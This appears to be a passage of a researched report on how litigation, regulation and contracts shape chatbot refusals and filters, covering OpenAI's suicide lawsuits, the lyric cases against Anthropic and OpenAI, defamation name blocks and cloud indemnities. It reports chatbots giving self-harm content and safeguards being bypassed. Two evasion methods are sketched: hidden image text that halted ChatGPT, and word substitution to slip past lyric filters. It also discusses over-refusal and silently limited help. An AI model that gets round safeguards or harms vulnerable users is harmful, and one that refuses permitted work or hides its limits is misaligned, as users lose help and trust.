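None of this shows how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which was released five days after the first Model Spec. OpenAI said in that document that it had not yet used the text in its current form, though parts came from earlier training guidelines. Training could also lag behind the February version. Internal training instructions would be much better evidence, and the family may obtain them as the lawsuit proceeds.

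The lawyers also count a few dozen chats a day on Adam's account in January 2025, 1.6% of which contained self-harm language, and 300 a day in April, 17% of which did. They attribute the rise to the February revision. The figures show how much danger Adam was in, but a deepening crisis could have produced the same numbers without any change in the model.

OpenAI revised the document again on 27 October 2025, five days after the date set for the amended complaint. It extended the self-harm section to cover delusions and mania, and changed "refusal or extra caution" to "refusal or safe completion" in a general passage on harmful requests. The Raines' lawsuit probably had no influence on the second change, because GPT-5 already used the safe-completion method before they sued.

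### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to the company, the chat history shows that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. It also argued that he broke its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm.

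OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family quoted selected parts of the chats, and that these parts need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal and reported in December that the Raines wanted only some of them to stay sealed. If the judge agrees, outsiders may be able to check both sides' accounts.

If the count is right, the 100 referrals are evidence that one safeguard worked. They don't refute the accusation, because a model can give out a crisis number and dangerous instructions in the same conversation. The argument about terms is also hard to reconcile with the Model Spec. OpenAI had written instructions for talking to suicidal people, so it almost certainly expected them to use ChatGPT. A jury could blame Adam for getting around the safeguards, or blame OpenAI because a 16-year-old could get around them.

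OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which product liability law does not apply, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Courts have usually treated software as a service. A ruling in OpenAI's favour could end the strict liability claims, but the negligence claims would survive.

The question remained open on 1 December 2026. At the end of January, Judge Stephen Murphy had ordered the Raine case coordinated with similar suits. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases in all. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and reports that Murphy paused them until a trial judge took over. The San Francisco Focal puts the group at 33, now before Judge Ethan Schulman.

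State governments have also sued OpenAI, but on a different theory. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. A company can reduce its exposure to such a charge by making its model safer or by promising less. The states' suits may therefore put less direct pressure on refusals than the Raines' suit, even though they cite some of the same harms.

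### What OpenAI changed after the suit

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on the day the Raines sued. The company wrote that ChatGPT was already trained not to comply when someone wrote that they wanted to hurt themselves, that classifiers blocked replies that went against that training, and that users who expressed suicidal intent got the details of a crisis line. OpenAI also admitted that the safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, and the family's lawyers now quote that admission.

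More changes followed over the next five months. Most of them resemble something that the Raines had asked for:

| Change | Date | Part of the product | Closest demand in the Raine complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing of conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models | September 2025 | Routing | None |
| Parental controls, with alerts to parents | September 2025 | Account | Parental controls and alerts |
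| Further training of GPT-5 on distress | October 2025 | Weights | Firmer refusals, in part |
| Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | December 2025 | Behaviour document | None |
| Age prediction | Announced September 2025, introduced January 2026 | Account | Age verification, in part |

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that the switch to them happens even when the user has chosen a faster model. Age prediction estimates from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18, and applies the teenage settings if so. In September 2025 Altman also promised that the version for teenagers would not discuss suicide even in creative writing. OpenAI later trained its models to connect an ordinary-looking request with earlier signs of distress, and to refuse it if necessary. None of these announcements includes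 the automatic end to conversations that the Raines had also requested.

The lawsuit probably sped some of this up. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that recent tragedies had led it to publish its plans earlier than intended. That explains the timing of the post but doesn't prove that the lawsuit prompted the plans. OpenAI faced other pressure in September, when the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and the Senate held a hearing at which Matthew Raine testified. Altman announced the teenage rules on the day of the hearing.

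In late October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also reported results from a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated grading found that the updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the version released in August.

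Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million would give a misleading figure, because the test conversations were much harder than typical ones. OpenAI also set the standard, chose the conversations and built the grader. Still, it measured the same behaviour before and after a change and gave dates, which is more than most companies provide. In these tests, the August model, released three weeks before the lawsuit, often fell short of OpenAI's own standard.

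Later complaints suggest that serious failures continued, if their allegations are true. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal reports that his family claims ChatGPT romanticised death, did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and agreed to schedule social media posts for after his death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) lists Habib's father among the parents suing OpenAI in a San Francisco court. By then OpenAI had announced every change in the table.

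### When a refusal fails the user

A flat "I can't help with that" protects a developer from the accusation that its model supplied a method, but it may leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. Crisis counsellors learn to ask directly about suicide, listen, and stay in contact until other help is available. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed research on the common fear that asking about suicide puts the idea into someone's head, and found no study in which asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts. Clinicians and researchers asked the questions in those studies, so the finding offers little reassurance about a chatbot that talks with a lonely teenager for hours every night.

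OpenAI's rules reflect the clinical approach. In the February 2025 Model Spec, a user says they might kill themselves, and OpenAI marks three replies as violations: one that changes the subject, one that offers cheerful reassurance, and one that only says the model isn't a therapist and gives a crisis number. The model should refuse to provide a method but keep talking to the person. By that standard, the instructions that the Raines call contradictory look reasonable as written, but they are much harder to follow over several months, when the same user alternates between confiding in the model and asking it for information.

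*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025) tested how well chatbots judge the risk of a question. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide from very low to very high risk, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly and never answered the very-high-risk ones, but they didn't distinguish meaningfully among the levels in between. Gemini was the least likely to answer directly at any level, and it often declined even to give basic statistics.

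Gemini gave the fewest dangerous answers, but a student or a worried parent would have found it the least useful. The test also used single questions, so it didn't measure how models respond after hundreds of messages. OpenAI admits its safeguards weaken in conversations that long.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-5 and the earlier GPT-4o. It judged 53% of GPT-5's replies harmful, and 43% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the group had tested the underlying model rather than ChatGPT, which has further safeguards, and had missed improvements made in October 2025. Both objections are fair, but the first also means that a business building on the underlying model may not get the protection that ChatGPT's users do.

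Even experts don't fully agree on what a good reply is. When OpenAI asked clinicians to grade its models' answers, any two of them agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A developer that follows one clinician's advice may therefore be sued and have another clinician testify that the advice was wrong.

Lawsuits are likely to push developers towards refusing anyway. A family can show a jury the exact words of a harmful answer. If a chatbot refuses to talk to someone who later dies, the transcript contains only a polite refusal and a phone number, and few lawyers would take the case. This bias is plausible, and OpenAI's promise of a teenage version that won't discuss suicide even in fiction is consistent with it. But under the company's revised rules, ChatGPT is still meant to support people in distress, so legal pressure has not produced a general policy of refusal.

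### Character.AI from lawsuit to bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to one of its characters. The company argued, as OpenAI does now, that it provided a service. A federal court in Florida disagreed in May 2025 because Garcia had alleged harms that arose from defects in the app's design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

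Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the judge as treating the app as a product where a claim arises from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A plaintiff therefore has a better chance challenging the lack of age checks than a particular sentence from the chatbot. A company that takes this ruling seriously has a strong reason to add age checks, time limits and alerts, and a weaker one to retrain its model to refuse. The ruling doesn't bind the California court that will decide the Raine case, and it settled only whether Garcia's claims could proceed.

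Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, two months after Garcia sued. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators about how such chat affects teenagers, even when content filters work. It did not mention Garcia, though her case had generated many of those reports. The ban in effect refused every open-ended chat request from a minor, and the company applied it at the account level because it no longer trusted that improving the model's answers would solve the problem.

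In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court will review the ruling that the app is a product, and outsiders can't tell whether the families obtained any changes to the app.

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). It is unclear from that wording how much of the damage came from lawsuits. The company is still operating while it looks for a buyer, and Disney has agreed to pay it $20 million for a permanent licence to its intellectual property.

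Bankruptcy weakens the threat of damages, and the filing pauses most lawsuits against Character.AI. Injured families generally have to wait until lenders who hold collateral are paid, then share what remains with other creditors.

Liability can still affect the chatbots in other ways. Bankruptcy doesn't stop regulators from enforcing safety laws against a company that keeps operating. A buyer may persuade the court to let it avoid old claims, but it would be liable for anything the characters did after the sale. If it wanted to let teenagers back in, it would have to weigh the revenue against the risk of new lawsuits, and unlike Character.AI, it might have plenty of money to lose.

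Plaintiffs can also pursue people and companies outside the bankruptcy. In the Garcia case, Tech Justice Law reports, the judge let the claims against Google proceed because Garcia had adequately alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. The judge also kept the two founders in the case. An investor or cloud provider that could face a similar claim has a reason to ask about a start-up's safeguards before the start-up runs out of money.

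### Laws that prescribe a response

Developers learn from lawsuits after the event that an answer was wrong, whereas California's SB 243 sets requirements in advance. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

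Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't require the chatbot to end the conversation, so an operator can comply by having it refuse to give dangerous information but keep talking with the user, as OpenAI's rules require.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it already had crisis referrals and reminders to take breaks, and it announced parental controls, routing and age prediction before the governor signed SB 243 that October. The signing of the law can't have prompted those decisions, but the bill had been before the legislature since January and may have encouraged them. The law does make some of these safeguards harder to remove. From July 2027 operators must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, a count that leaves out any crisis the chatbot failed to recognise.

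An Illinois law signed in August 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist would or make treatment decisions. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The law allows general chatbots that aren't presented as therapy, so ChatGPT can respond to someone in Chicago who describes their depression, but a product designed for that purpose may be illegal.

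The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, a mental health support app, had blocked users in Illinois and was telling them that the state's legislation was to blame. Another app, Earkick, stayed available there but toned down its marketing, describing itself as a chatbot for self-care. Ash's makers complained that the state had banned apps like theirs while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. They have a commercial interest in making that argument, but Illinois users who have lost access to Ash can still use ChatGPT.

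## Copyright and defamation claims

Copyright and defamation claims can be easier to connect to a specific refusal than the Raine family's lawsuit. These claims usually concern particular words, such as a verse of a song or a false accusation against a named person, which a developer can block with a filter or a line in a system prompt. The Raine complaint covers months of conversation, and OpenAI changed most parts of its product after the family sued.

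### The music publishers' agreement with Anthropic

Eight music publishers, including Concord and Universal, sued Anthropic on 18 October 2023 over the lyrics to 500 songs. They alleged that Anthropic had copied the lyrics to train Claude and that Claude reproduced them for users. A month later they asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is ongoing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Spar Over AI's Lyrical Intentions* (2024), they wanted Anthropic to keep guardrails that stop its products from reproducing their lyrics, and to stop training future models on those lyrics.

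*Parties agree to stipulation* (2024), a post on the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that the two sides settled the request about guardrails by agreement, as Judge Eumi Lee had strongly recommended at a hearing. They signed a stipulation, a formal agreement in a lawsuit, on 30 December 2024, and Lee made it a court order on 2 January 2025.

Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails and apply consistent ones to the input and output of any new model. Anthropic may change the guardrails as long as it does not "materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails".

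While the lawsuit lasts, the publishers can complain in writing if Claude still reproduces any part of their lyrics or creates works derived from them. Anthropic must then investigate, and the publishers must cooperate. After investigating, Anthropic must either explain in detail when and how it will fix the problem or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can also ask the judge to step in quickly, and she can enforce the agreement.

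This is stronger evidence than a company's announcement. If Anthropic weakened its lyric guardrails, it would risk breaching a court order, and the opposing parties would have the right and a strong motive to object. OpenAI, by contrast, could withdraw its parental controls without asking a judge. Anthropic's duty also covers models it hadn't built when it signed.

The order is weaker evidence of what Claude does. It doesn't specify how the guardrails work or how often they must succeed, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether a change had materially weakened them. Anthropic already had the guardrails before the order and only promised to keep them. Slashdot's *Music Publishers Reach Deal With AI Giant Anthropic Over Copyrighted Song Lyrics* reposts a statement in which the company called the agreement consistent with its existing priorities.

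The lawsuit probably led Anthropic to strengthen its guardrails, even if the order didn't. The publishers say that Anthropic added guardrails only after the suit, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic says it had long used them and later strengthened them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The publishers' own amended complaint also alleged that Anthropic had some "limited guardrails" before they sued, so Anthropic probably had some already.

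### When a guardrail becomes evidence

Lee refused the rest of the injunction in March 2025. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* explains that her decision concerned only training, because the stipulation had already dealt with Claude's output. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* quotes the publishers' response that Anthropic had "conceded the merits" of their claims about output. The stipulation, however, states that neither side admits fault.

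That month Lee also dismissed the claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement, but let the publishers try again. One reason for the dismissal, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), was that the publishers hadn't shown that Anthropic knew or should have known of any such infringement.

The publishers used the guardrails to fill that gap. They alleged that Anthropic received a notice each time a request for their lyrics triggered a guardrail, that it collected such requests to improve the system, and that it studied cases where the guardrails had failed. Lee accepted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) that these allegations, if true, would show that Anthropic knew of specific infringements. Anthropic called them "not true", but at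 that stage she had to assume they were true.

This reasoning could discourage developers from keeping good records. A company that logs every blocked request learns which songs people want and which tricks work, but a plaintiff can use the log to prove what the company knew. Removing the filter would also be risky, because a company can be liable if it knows of infringing material and doesn't take simple measures against it. A cautious lawyer might prefer a filter that blocks lyrics but stores as little as possible, which would make the filter harder to improve.

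The theory never reached a trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the publishers moved to drop both claims about users' infringement, and that Lee paused the case for 90 days partly because of the complications.

The main remaining dispute about output is over who makes the copy when Claude outputs song lyrics. Anthropic argues that the person who writes the prompt does, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the examples. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers reply that Anthropic chose the training material, and that some users received lyrics they hadn't asked for. If Anthropic wins this dispute, business customers will have more reason to want copyright indemnities.

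The publishers' investigators report that Claude gave them exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs now in the case when they asked directly. Claude also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of indirect requests. These results help explain why Anthropic needed to strengthen its guardrails if the tests came first, but they show that the guardrails failed badly if the tests came afterwards. Anyone repeating the tests would need the prompts and dates. Law360 reported that Anthropic asked the court in December 2025 to make the publishers hand over prompts and outputs, and that the publishers objected.

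Neither Anthropic nor the music publishers defends a chatbot that prints whole songs on request. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is against the law. The two sides disagree more about altered lyrics and new songs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026), the publishers' lawyer said at a hearing on 21 October 2026 that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months.

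Lee suggested that day that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (lawful copying without permission) but issued no ruling, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. If she finds mash-ups lawful, the publishers could still send notices about them under the stipulation, but Anthropic would have good reason to reply that it won't act.

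The same publishers filed a second suit in January 2026, for $3 billion. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge later dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs against Anthropic and Amodei but let the publishers amend them. So far, only the first case has produced a court order about what Claude may print.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich in November 2024 over the lyrics to nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Männer". The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple requests, and the court found the texts too long and complex for the match to be coincidence.

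OpenAI argued, much as Anthropic does, that users were responsible for what they prompted. The court held OpenAI responsible because the requests were so simple that the model, more than the user, determined the reply. It also found infringement where ChatGPT got some words wrong, as long as the original was still recognisable.

The judges went further than Lee's order. They held that the model had memorised the songs, and that a memorised song in its weights is a copy. Germany lets companies copy works in order to analyse them, but the court decided that this exception doesn't cover keeping the songs in a finished model. On that reasoning, a filter that blocks infringing answers would still leave infringing copies in the model. OpenAI would have to retrain the model, find a reliable way to remove the songs from it, or buy a licence.

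A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model, were not an infringing copy because they did not store copies of the training images. Under the two rulings, a developer that sells the same model in both countries may need only a filter in the UK but a different set of weights in Germany. The Munich ruling was open to appeal. OpenAI disagreed with it and stressed that it concerned a limited set of lyrics.

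GEMA and the American publishers would both accept payment. GEMA had published a licensing model for AI companies before it sued, and the publishers write that Anthropic has the resources to pay for a licence. If a developer bought the right to display lyrics, its model could stop refusing to print them. Copyright claims may therefore lead to fewer refusals in the long run, at least at companies that can afford the licences.

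### Sora and the King estate

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own app, on 30 September 2025. Users quickly filled the app with famous cartoon characters. OpenAI had initially expected copyright owners to opt out if they objected. On 3 October Altman promised them more detailed control over how people used their characters. The Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade group, publicly demanded action on 6 October, too late to have prompted Altman's promise, though studios may well have complained privately before he made it.

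OpenAI's block on videos of Martin Luther King Jr. is a clearer example because the company publicly gave a complaint as its reason. Sora users had made videos showing King in demeaning scenes, and his estate complained. On 16 October OpenAI and the estate announced that Sora had paused videos of King at the estate's request while the company strengthened its guardrails for historical figures.

The estate's claim concerns King's likeness, which copyright doesn't cover. In 1982, Georgia's highest court recognised a right to control the commercial use of a dead person's likeness, in a case about plastic busts of King. Blocking King's likeness goes further than the complaint, because it stops a teacher's video about the civil rights movement as well as the insulting ones. OpenAI acknowledged that people have strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but decided families should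 have the final say.

### Limits on quotation

Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its Claude apps. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison compared the published text with a leaked version that also included instructions for web search. The leaked version limited Claude to one quotation of fewer than 15 words from its search results per answer and banned song lyrics "in ANY form". It also instructed Claude never to admit to copyright infringement, on the grounds that Claude isn't a lawyer.

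Those instructions read as though someone concerned about legal risk helped write them. They leaked a few months after the stipulation, and their ban on lyrics would help Anthropic comply with it. But the limit on quotation also covers news articles, which the music publishers don't own, so their lawsuit can't be the whole explanation.

Taken literally, a ban on lyrics in any form covers "The Star-Spangled Banner", although Francis Scott Key wrote the words in 1814 and no one owns them. It also covers quoting one line of a new song for a critic to discuss, which both American and German law often allow. These refusals aren't over-refusals, even where the law permits the quotation, because Anthropic's instructions require them.

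Filters that look for matching text have trouble with small changes. Suppose a filter blocks any answer with ten consecutive words from a known song. If the model changes every tenth word, the longest match is nine words, and the user still gets 90% of the lyrics. The developer could lower the limit to five words, but a model that changed every fifth word could still give the user 80% of the song, and the filter would now block many essays that quote a single line. Looser matching can catch more altered copies but makes more mistakes. The Munich court's test was whether the original remained recognisable, which is much harder to put into software than a word count.

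### The names ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name David Mayer. It would begin an answer, stop at the name and display the error "I'm unable to produce a response". They soon found five more names with the same effect. Ars Technica had first noticed the problem with one of the names in mid-2023, and its article *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Benj Edwards, 2024) gives the likely explanation.

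| Name | Who he is | Complaint known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Mayor in Australia | Threatened to sue in 2023 over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor in Washington | Wrote in 2023 about an invented sexual harassment allegation, but did not sue |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Law professor at Harvard | None |
| David Faber | Probably the CNBC journalist | None |
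| Guido Scorza | Board member of Italy's data protection authority | None confirmed, though a privacy request is possible |
| David Mayer | Unclear | None |

Hood's case is the best documented. ChatGPT claimed he went to prison for a bribery scandal that he had actually reported, and his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error. He later decided not to sue. The link between a complaint and the block is plausible but weaker for Turley, and there is no public complaint to connect with the block for the other four.

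OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, and ChatGPT could write it again by early December. The company didn't explain the other five blocked names at the time or publish a list. People could discover a block only by triggering it, and someone whose name was blocked might never find out.

The filter blocked every David Faber, so a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't use ChatGPT to sort a class list. Pranksters could also trigger it deliberately. Edwards reports that Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, hid the words "David Mayer" in faint type in an image, and ChatGPT stopped responding when it read them. A website owner could have used the same trick to stop ChatGPT from summarising a page.

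A name filter also doesn't prevent defamation very well. If ChatGPT described "the mayor of Hepburn Shire" as a convicted criminal, local readers would know that this meant Hood, but a filter on his name wouldn't block the claim. The same filter would block a true account that named him and described how he exposed the scandal.

OpenAI had already explained why it used such a crude method. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date inside the model, and couldn't block it without blocking everything else about the person.

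ChatGPT has since gained web search, which lets it check facts about a person before answering. It had falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, as the murderer of two of his children. By the time noyb complained on his behalf in March 2025, ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story because it now looked him up. Like the judges in Munich, noyb did not consider an acceptable answer enough, and it still demanded that OpenAI correct the model itself because the false association might remain in the weights.

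### Warnings in Walters v. OpenAI

The first American defamation case against OpenAI to reach a decision gave developers a reason to add warnings. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open his link, then produced a summary anyway. It falsely claimed that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights group.

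Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia judge ruled for the company on 19 May 2025. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact, since ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he had the real complaint to compare it with. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, partly because it had worked to reduce false answers and told users that errors remained. Riehl never believed the accusation, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm from it.

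On these facts, OpenAI didn't need to make ChatGPT refuse questions about real people, because its warnings lowered the chance of a successful claim (p in the earlier formula). The ruling also gives developers some reason to make their models more accurate, because the judge counted OpenAI's efforts to do so in its favour. But the ruling might not help a developer if an employer believed a false answer and turned down a job applicant, and it doesn't bind courts in other states.

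Hood's lawyers had asked OpenAI for a correction, which Walters hadn't done before suing. Once a company knows that its model repeats a specific false claim about someone, a general warning about mistakes looks like a poor excuse. Blocking the person's name stops the claim faster than retraining, which may not work. This would explain why OpenAI used warnings for most people but a hard block for Hood.

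### Starbuck's claims against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, an American campaigner against corporate diversity programmes, discovered in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He complained to Meta and sued the company in Delaware in April 2025. By his account, Meta stopped the chatbot from writing about him, but its voice feature later repeated the accusations. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised publicly and admitted that "the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem".

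Meta and Starbuck settled in August 2025. Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI, and they said in a joint statement that the company had made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias since it began working with him. His complaint was about false statements concerning him, but the settlement extended to how the chatbot treats politics in general. Federal neutrality rules for AI that the government buys were pushing in a similar direction, so a later change in the chatbot's political answers could have more than one cause.

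The settlement favours retraining over refusal, because Starbuck objected to the block on his name as well as to the false statements, and blocking one name can't correct a political slant. But Meta didn't publish tests of its chatbot from before and after the settlement, and outsiders can't see what the settlement requires of Meta or whether Starbuck could enforce it. The music publishers can take Anthropic back to court if Claude starts reproducing their lyrics again, but a user who thinks Meta's chatbot has become less accurate, or just more favourable to Starbuck's politics, has no comparable right.

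Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over false accusations in its models' output. Google replied that most of his examples came from Bard, an early version of its chatbot, and that it tells users about such errors and works to reduce them. OpenAI had made much the same points against Walters. But Starbuck says he had repeatedly told Google about the false statements, so his case raises the question of whether a general warning still protects a developer after the victim has complained, which the Georgia court didn't have to answer.

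## Commercial contracts and cloud terms

People can sue a business over what its chatbot writes, even if the business had no part in training the model. Before the business signs a contract, its lawyers will want to know who would pay for such a lawsuit. Companies that sell access to models offer to cover some of the risk on certain conditions, a few of which specify what the software must block. Other customers complain that it blocks too much, and developers have started to offer them versions that refuse less.

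### From the developer to the user

Suppose a greeting-card company builds an assistant that helps shoppers write verses. OpenAI trained the model, Microsoft hosts it on Azure, and a shopper types in a request.

| Party | How it can tighten refusals | How it can loosen them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Retrain the model, widen its own filters | Retrain the model, narrow its filters, approve a customer for special access |
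| Cloud host | Add filters, make them a condition of legal cover | Let customers adjust or remove its filters |
| Business | Write a stricter system prompt, choose stricter filter settings | Choose looser settings where the host allows it, apply for special access |
| End user | Stop asking | Reword the request, or try to trick the model |

Anyone in the chain above the shopper can make the assistant stricter on their own, but loosening a restriction usually takes permission from whoever built it. For example, the card company can't remove a refusal that OpenAI trained into the weights.

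Contract terms also pass from one party to the next. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, a business that buys directly from OpenAI must make sure its own users follow OpenAI's documentation. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement prohibits customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Hospitals that buy ChatGPT for Healthcare agree not to use it to analyse heart traces or medical images. Like a usage policy, that term binds the hospital, but a doctor who uploads a heart trace may still get an answer.

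Anthropic built one of its contract terms, a ban on using Claude to develop competing models, into the model itself. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the documentation for Fable 5, in which Anthropic says it has also limited Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. The company's main stated reason was that recent models can speed up their own development, but it added that safeguards would restrain the people most willing to break the contract. Users initially could not tell when Claude was being limited. After an outcry, Anthropic told Wired, in a statement that Willison reposted, "We made the wrong tradeoff". It promised to make the safeguards visible but did not promise to remove them.

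In its report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the models had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to claude.ai's system prompt largely fixed the problem. A business that connects its own software to either model doesn't get that prompt, so it would have to write its own.

### Default filters on hosted models

Azure's default filter covers subjects including sexual content, violence and self-harm, according to Microsoft definitions reposted by kurtsh (2025). As described earlier, customers can adjust the filter but need special approval to switch it off, and Google doesn't let customers configure some of its filters.

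The filter for protected material, which catches song lyrics, removes matching text in filter mode and only labels it in annotate mode. A business can also run the filter asynchronously. The text then appears while the check is still under way, so the filter may flag lyrics after the user has read them.

Microsoft says it built this filter because many customers were apprehensive about infringement claims (Shao, 2024, *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety*). It previewed the filter in November 2023 and made it a condition of some customers' copyright protection from 1 December. This is an unusually clear link between legal worries and a filter, though the explanation comes from a product announcement that names no customer who asked for the filter.

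Anthropic controls Claude's cybersecurity filters even when another company hosts the model. A customer that uses Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud must apply to Anthropic for looser safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. But the choice of host can still limit who is eligible. Anthropic normally requires that people be able to review automated safety flags, which Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support. For now, only organisations with an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules can join the programme through Bedrock.

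### What the indemnities require

Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims over what its AI products write. A company that uses a ready-made Copilot, Microsoft's own AI assistant, can't change the safety systems and doesn't have to meet any conditions about them. A company that builds its own product on Azure OpenAI must:

- instruct the model in its system prompt to prevent copyright infringement
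- test the product for copied material, deal with any significant copying, and keep a report to show Microsoft if someone sues
- for products that generate open-ended text, keep on the filter against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's rules) and the protected-material filter, which "must be configured on in filter mode"

Microsoft is more flexible about computer code. A customer may use annotate mode if it complies with any licence the filter cites, probably because much public code is licensed for reuse, while song lyrics rarely are. Products that generate images or fall outside the listed uses need no extra filters, so a tool that only sorts customer emails may keep its cover without the protected-material filter.

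Microsoft can add conditions by publishing them on the same web page, and existing customers then have six months to comply. This lets Microsoft tighten the filters in thousands of products without negotiating with each customer or asking OpenAI to retrain its models.

OpenAI's own indemnity has broader exclusions. It does not apply if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". Read literally, this excludes a business that never turned on an optional filter, as well as one that turned it off. Because the exclusion also applies to users' actions, one shopper who gets around a filter might leave the card company without cover.

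OpenAI also excludes output the customer has modified, output the customer should have known was likely to infringe, and anything from a beta product. Both companies exclude trademark claims over commercial use. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example of a marketing logo that happens to resemble someone else's.

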